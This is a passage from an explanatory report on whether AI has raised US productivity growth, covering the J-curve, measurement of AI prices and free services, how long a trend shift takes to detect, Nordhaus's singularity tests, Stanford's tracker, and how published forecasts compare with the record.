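Spending the saved hour on more of the same work may not raise a firm's output either. Soto and colleagues note that a 10 percent improvement on one task does not give a firm 10 percent more output if something else limits production. If programmers write code faster but every release waits for a security review, unreviewed code piles up. This is the weak-links argument applied to a single company. Saving one person time can also create work for another, for example when a manager has to check a long document that an assistant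 produced in minutes.

Some gains from AI cancel out between firms. If two law firms each use AI to prepare more thorough arguments against the other, both may report large benefits in a survey, but their clients are no more likely to win than before.

Hours saved can also understate the benefits, because workers may use AI to do better work in the same time or to do things they would not otherwise have attempted. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (*AI, Productivity, and Work*, 2026) surveyed executives at American firms and found that the gains came mainly through innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs. Executives reported that AI had raised productivity and expected larger gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services.

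The same survey found adoption to be "widespread but shallow," and measured productivity gains were smaller than those the executives perceived. Part of the difference may come from the executives' optimism about a technology they had chosen to buy. Part may be delay, if firms have improved products that customers have not yet bought. And when a firm wins customers from its rivals, its gain does not raise productivity across the economy as a whole.

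Carollo and colleagues likewise find that most firms use AI only lightly or not at all. Furman divides firms into three groups. Some are less productive for now because they employ people to work out how to use AI but have not yet seen results. Most have not seriously adopted it. Perhaps 10 percent have learned to use it well and gained substantially.

Suppose that last group produces 10 percent of output and has become 10 percent more productive, while firms producing 20 percent of output have become 2 percent less productive. The total gain is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 percent, close to Furman's estimate of half a point. So a technology could transform some companies and barely change the national figures. Furman argues that this leaves a lot of room for growth if the other firms eventually learn to do the same.

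### The productivity J-curve

The firms in Furman's first group are an example of the productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson described in earlier research with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. To use a new technology well, a firm has to retrain its staff, redesign its work and develop new products. This is an investment, like building a factory, but the national accounts mostly do not count it. Measured productivity falls at first because employees are spending time on work that is not counted as output. It rises later, when the investment increases measured output.

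For output per hour, the error is approximately:

measured growth ≈ true growth − rise in the share of output that goes into unmeasured investment

The effect appears in a simple economy of 100 workers, each of whom normally produces one unit a year. In some years a few of them stop producing and reorganise the work around AI. Each year of this reorganising permanently raises output by 0.2 percent.

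| Year | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Measured growth | Growth with the investment counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 2 | 98.0 | −2.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 96.4 | −1.6% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 4 | 97.2 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 102.0 | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 102.0 | 0 | 0 |

The statistics understate productivity in years 1 and 2, because they omit the investment, and overstate it in year 4. Most of the 5 percent jump comes from four workers returning to ordinary production. The lasting gain is 2 percent, and growth then stops. So even if Brynjolfsson is right that the harvest has begun, some of the measured growth would be temporary.

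If American firms had gradually moved an extra 1 percent of all working time into reorganisation between 2022 and 2026, this error would have made measured growth too low by about 0.25 percentage points a year. When those hours returned to normal production, measured growth would be too high by the same total. BLS already counts some intangible capital, including software and research, which limits the unmeasured part. In 2024 such assets accounted for 1.6 of the 2.7 percentage points of growth in capital input.

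The J-curve is a reasonable explanation for why a useful technology might have no visible effect for years. It is harder to use as evidence that AI is behind the recent pickup. A large investment phase should have pushed measured growth below normal in 2023 and 2024, but growth was normal in 2023 and unusually fast in 2024. Other factors could have hidden the dip, though they could equally well have produced the growth that followed.

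### Free services and falling prices

Some benefits of AI never enter GDP at all. Many people use chatbots free of charge, and GDP does not include the consumer surplus.

The size of this surplus is hard to know, but arithmetic sets some limits. If 100 million Americans each value AI at $500 a year more than they pay for it, the missing benefit is $50 billion, or about 0.15 percent of GDP. Over four years, it would have added 0.04 percentage points a year to growth. To add half a point a year, each would have to value AI at about $6,700 a year above its price. Some programmers and researchers surely do, but few casual users would. Much of this benefit also lies outside market output, as did the benefit of the free internet services that economists debated in the 2010s.

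Measuring prices could become a larger problem because AI models improve quickly. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times as efficient each year. It is hard to adjust a price index for such improvements because providers charge by the token, a small unit of text. Soto and colleagues note that a better model may cost more per token but use fewer tokens per task.

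If households and foreign customers spent 0.1 percent of GDP on AI services and quality per dollar tripled in a year, but the price index showed no change, measured GDP growth would be too low by about 0.1 percentage points. If that spending reached 0.5 percent of GDP, the error would exceed half a percentage point a year. This measurement problem is the most likely to matter for the growth rate because it grows with the industry.

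The official price indexes may already contain errors of this kind. Software prices have risen recently, and Carollo and colleagues think new AI features may be part of the reason. Counting the whole increase as inflation would leave out the improvement in the software.

Services that use AI raise a similar difficulty, because statisticians often infer their output from revenue. If an accounting firm uses AI to prepare the same number of tax returns and charges half as much for each, its revenue halves. Unless the price index reflects the price cut, the firm's measured output also halves, even though the firm has become much more efficient.

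Errors in measuring AI sales to other businesses partly cancel. If statisticians underestimate how much AI a bank buys, they underestimate the AI company's output and overestimate the bank's contribution by the same amount. GDP is unaffected, but the gain is counted in the bank's industry instead of the AI company's, which makes comparisons between AI producers and AI users less reliable.

Errors in equipment prices can even make TFP look too high. If official price indexes miss improvements in imported AI chips, the error hardly affects GDP, as with imported computers after 2004. But firms have more computing capital than the statistics show, and growth accounting attributes the extra capital's output to TFP.

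## How to tell whether growth has left its trend

If productivity growth rose permanently from 2 to 3 percent a year, output per hour would double every 23 years instead of every 35. Even a change this large would take about nine years to detect in US data, because growth varies so much from year to year. A rise of 0.1 percentage points would take centuries to detect, while a rise of 10 percentage points would take less than a year. Economists therefore also watch other quantities that should change if AI transforms the economy, such as interest rates and the share of income that goes to owners of capital.

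### How long a shift takes to show

Let σ be the standard deviation of yearly productivity growth, which is roughly the typical distance between one year's growth and the average. (It is unrelated to the elasticity of substitution, which has the same symbol.) Over n years, good and bad years partly cancel, and the average has a standard error of σ ÷ √n. By a common rule, a difference is statistically significant once it exceeds two standard errors. If trend growth shifts by d points, the average should reach that threshold when:

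n = (2σ ÷ d)²

With a σ of 1.5 points, a one-point shift in growth takes (3 ÷ 1)² = 9 years to detect. A shift half as large takes four times as long. The table gives the detection time in years for three values of σ.

| Shift in points a year | σ = 1.3 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 680 | 900 | 2,100 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 36 | 85 |
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |

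The middle value fits the long American record. Edge and colleagues found that the standard deviation was about as large as the trend shifts of the 1970s and 1990s, which were roughly 1.5 points each. Their data for 1990 to 2003 give a σ of 1.3. Recent years have been more erratic, with a σ of 2.3 for 2020 to 2025. Output per hour rose by 5.5 percent in 2020 and fell by 1.6 percent in 2022, according to the 2025 and 2026 editions, respectively, of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*.

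The formula understates the wait because it assumes that the shift is sudden and permanent, that economists know when it began, that one year's fluctuation is unrelated to the next, and that BLS never revises its figures. Even if these assumptions hold, a real shift has only a 50 percent chance of being statistically significant by the end of the wait. Raising that chance to 80 percent doubles the wait, to 18 years for a one-point shift.

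The formula also treats the old trend as known exactly. If economists estimate it from m earlier years, that estimate has an error too, and the condition becomes:

1/n + 1/m = (d ÷ 2σ)²

With the 12 years from 2007 to 2019 as the baseline, a one-point shift takes 36 years to detect. No amount of new data makes the shift detectable if the baseline is nine years or less. A baseline that starts in 1947 shortens the detection time to about ten years, but it averages over periods of fast and slow growth.

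Output per hour has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster since late 2019 than in the previous business cycle. With a σ of 1.5, that difference is about 1.4 standard errors, even if the earlier rate is treated as exact. The difference from the average since 1947 is under 0.2 standard errors.

A real shift in growth can also pass the test and later disappear. Growth averaged 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, up from 1.5 percent. The difference was 2.6 standard errors, but the faster growth ended after nine years.

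### Why forecasters recognise shifts late

Edge and colleagues' rule, which moves the estimated trend 11.5 percent of the way toward each new growth figure, comes from a model in which each year's growth is the trend plus noise, and the trend itself drifts. They call this fraction the gain. If q is the variance of the trend's yearly drift divided by the variance of the noise, then:

gain = (q ÷ 2) × (√(1 + 4/q) − 1)

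Their preferred gain of 0.115 implies that q is about 0.015. With noise of 1.5 points, the trend would typically drift by less than 0.2 points a year, so a forecaster should treat most of any surprise as temporary.

The gain is uncertain. Edge and colleagues also tried values of 0.08 and 0.22. A forecaster would take about eight years to recognise half of a permanent shift with the lower value and slightly under three with the higher one. The 90 percent confidence interval for one published estimate includes zero, and a gain of zero would mean that the trend never changes. A test for a single break in nonfarm output per hour, using data from 1948 to 2003, gave a p-value of about 10 percent, so data with no break would produce evidence at least that strong about one time in ten.

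Data revisions caused much of the delay in recognizing the productivity revival of the 1990s. In early 1997, official figures put productivity growth at 0.2 percent for 1995 and 0.7 percent for 1996, so the revival looked like a slowdown. By early 2000, those figures had been revised to 1.0 and 2.7 percent. Recent estimates have also changed between releases. BLS put average productivity growth since late 2019 at 2.1 percent a year in its release for the second quarter of 2026, and at 2.3 percent one quarter later. About half of that increase came from one fast quarter, and the rest came from revisions and rounding.

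*The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, notes that within a short time economists found very different views of long-run growth plausible. It concludes that the trend changes often, is hard to identify in real time, or both.

If people are slow to recognise a rise in trend growth, interest rates could stay fairly low for years afterwards. In Edge and colleagues' model, long-term rates jump and investment falls if everyone recognises the rise immediately. When people learn about it gradually, rates rise slowly while investment and employment boom.

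If growth jumped by 10 points, the rule, with a gain of 0.115, would raise the estimated trend by only 1.15 points after a year. But a jump that large would be a surprise of almost seven standard deviations, which would be good evidence that the rule no longer applied.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) proposes six tests, some of which do not depend on growth figures. It defines a singularity as the point at which growth passes 20 percent a year, a lower threshold than Davidson's 30 percent and far short of infinite output.

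In Nordhaus's model, firms combine labour with rapidly improving information capital, such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, firms rely more and more on information capital, and growth keeps rising. If it is below 1, labour limits growth. In one simulation, Nordhaus holds labour constant, improves capital by 10 percent a year and sets the elasticity at 1.25. Growth passes 20 percent when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent, and becomes extreme after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrinks, but their wages grow faster and faster.

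The first test is whether capital can easily replace labour, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1. Nordhaus rated the result ambiguous because he found that estimates cluster around 1. The elasticity appears to be above 1 for information capital alone, but for equipment it may have fallen below 1 since 2000.

If growth has left its trend, productivity growth should also be rising. Instead, total factor productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. Nordhaus points out that causes other than AI could also produce a rise.

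He rated the test of capital's share of income positive. The share had risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and almost 0.5 points a year since 2000. At the faster rate, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Part of the increase may come from housing or measurement error, so he treated his figures as an upper bound.

The ratio of capital to output should rise at an increasing rate, because information capital accumulates faster than output grows. In the American data, the overall ratio had fallen slowly since 1960. Information capital had grown relative to output, but it was too small a share of total capital to reverse the decline.

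Information capital should also make up a growing share of all capital. Its share had grown, mainly because of software and other intellectual property, though the share of computers and related equipment had recently declined. Nordhaus calculated that information capital would take more than a century to dominate.

The remaining test is for a productivity boom missing from the official statistics. If computers and software were improving much faster than those statistics show, the industries that use them would appear to produce more output from the same inputs, and their measured TFP would rise quickly. Nordhaus found no such broad rise outside the information technology industries.

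He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending toward products with rapidly falling prices, using data on 89 categories since 1929. They were shifting slightly away from those products, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. In his model, a strong shift toward them could speed up growth but could not cause a singularity.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. According to the Overcoming Bias blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, four of the six predictions had the wrong sign. That is slightly too strong, because Nordhaus called one of those four ambiguous.

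### Signs that may appear late

Nordhaus gets his dates by extending slow trends in straight lines, but the process he describes accelerates. His tests are therefore better evidence about the economy of 2017 than about how far away a singularity was. One commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* similarly objects that Nordhaus relies on fairly little, short-run data and on a model with strong assumptions about how technology changes.

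A small automated sector could raise growth sharply with little warning. Suppose it starts at 0.1 percent of output and doubles every year while the rest of the economy stays the same size. It would add 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.8 in the fourth and 1.6 in the fifth. With a σ of 1.5, average growth over those five years would be less than one standard error above normal. The sector would then add about 3 points in the sixth year and 6 in the seventh, which is the first year the average would be more than two standard errors above normal. In the eighth year it would add about 11 points.

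Some of the tests could also miss a growth explosion. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if the share of tasks that people do shrinks toward zero without reaching it, capital's share of income settles near 36 percent. This happens even in their computer-industry case, in which growth explodes. Tasks in that model are also hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 0.3. An economy could therefore fail Nordhaus's tests of substitutability and capital's share while its growth accelerated without limit.

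The capital-output ratio could even fall, the opposite of what he expected. In the earlier example of a fully automated economy, the number of machines grows 8-fold in 30 years and output grows 16-fold. The ratio therefore halves as growth doubles, at least if statisticians count better technology separately from the number of machines.

### Stanford's tracker

Brynjolfsson's Digital Economy Lab at Stanford has updated Nordhaus's tests and now publishes monthly results. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of the tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. It drops substitutability and hidden productivity growth because reliable, regular estimates are hard to get, and the capital-output ratio because that ratio could move either way.

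The tracker has 12 indicators, including GDP growth, real interest rates and energy use. Two of them measure how much of the spending on a product ends up with the owners of capital, across its whole supply chain. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines made the product, its parts and the machines that made them, without paid labour. These two are the most specific to full automation, because a recession or a change in interest rates could not easily push them close to 100 percent.

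For each indicator, the Lab fits a trend to past data, usually from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates many possible values for later years, with the indicator fluctuating around its 2010 trend level, and compares the latest one-year average with the results. An average at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th to the 95th as mild evidence. One at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral. The ratings of July 1, 2026 were:

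| Rating | Indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | GDP growth; TFP growth; growth in output per hour; capital's supply-chain share in electronics; the highest such share in any industry; energy consumption |
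| Contradictory | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. All three direct measures of growth and both supply-chain measures are neutral. In the May reading, reported in the Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), seven indicators were neutral, three mild and two strong. The difference is the real interest rate, which the Lab had previously rated neutral.

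If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, chance alone would produce about two mild ratings, fewer than one strong rating and two or three contradictory ones. The actual ratings favour transformation more than that, but several indicators overlap, and the Lab deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Both strong ratings are for shares that were already rising before generative AI, so neither indicates a recent break.

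Capital's share has kept rising, however. BLS reported that labour received 52.8 percent of nonfarm business output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. That leaves 47.2 percent for capital. At the rate Nordhaus used, capital's share would take about 70 more years to reach his threshold of 80 percent, so his date of around 2100 has hardly moved.

### Forecasts against the record

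The record can already rule out some forecasts, mostly those that implied large changes by now. Forecasts of small boosts are much harder to test. Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's differ by about 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year. If TFP growth is as noisy as growth in output per hour, telling the two apart would take 25 years, but both forecasts cover only ten.

Some newer forecasts should be easier to test. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15 percent a year.

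| Forecast | What it implied | Record so far | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters, 2004 | Output per hour grows 2.6% a year for ten years | About 1.3% a year | Contradicted |
| Hanson's growth modes, 2000 | World output grows slightly over 5% a year, 2000–19 | About 3.7% a year | Contradicted |
| Roodman's curve, 2020 | World output grows nearly 8% a year, 2019–26 | Less than half that | Contradicted |
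| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry case | GDP per person grows 4.2% in 2020 and over 6% by 2030 | About 2% a year | Contradicted |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | Growth of 2% in 2020 and 2.5% by 2075 | About 2% a year | Fits, as does an unchanged trend |
| Brynjolfsson's bet | Output per hour grows 1.8% a year in the 2020s | 2.3% a year | Fits so far |
| Gordon, 2012 | Long-run growth in GDP per person of about 1% or less | About 2% a year recently | Does not fit so far, but covers decades |
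| Acemoglu, CBO and Penn Wharton | AI adds 0.07 to 0.15 points a year | No clear AI effect | Cannot be told from zero |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | AI adds 0.7 points a year to TFP growth | TFP growth of 0.8% in 2025 | Cannot be tested yet |
| Anthropic's first estimate and Merali, 2025 | AI adds 1.8 points a year for ten years | Output per hour up 2.4% in the past year | Testable about three years after the boost starts |
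| Surveyed economists and official forecasters | GDP grows 2.5% or about 2% a year, 2025–29 | Less than two years of data | Cannot be told apart |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | AI adds under half a point by 2030 | No data yet | Hard to tell from zero |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | GDP growth of 15% a year by 2030 | No data yet | Testable within a year of the jump |

The computer-industry case does not match the data because it starts in 2020. Six years of growth at 4.2 percent would have raised GDP per person by 28 percent, compared with 13 percent on the old trend, and the simulated gain is larger still because growth keeps rising after the first year. But Jones and Tonetti present the case as an illustration of what would happen if AI broke with the past. The model does not require that break to come in 2020, and the same simulation started in 2027 would be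 consistent with all the data so far.

Roodman's and Hanson's failures are stronger evidence against their methods, because both fitted curves to past output and those curves did not fit the years that followed. Roodman's full model allows for random shocks, though, so a few years of slow growth do not rule it out.

TFP growth slowed in both 2024 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). But two years are too few to reject even Aghion and Bunel's forecast, because TFP might have grown more slowly without AI.

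Brynjolfsson's bet is a weak test of whether the trend has changed. With an annual standard deviation of 1.5 points, a ten-year average has a standard error of almost half a point. If trend growth had stayed at the 1.5 percent of the previous cycle, the average would still have had about a one-in-four chance of reaching the bet's 1.8 percent threshold. If trend growth had returned to its 2.2 percent average since 1947, even with no contribution from AI, the chance would have been about four in five.

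The extreme scenario would be visible in labour data as well as GDP. In it, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Nordhaus expected labour's share to decline in the distant future, giving people time to prepare. A fall of 15 points in about four years would be roughly eight times as fast as the trend he extrapolated.
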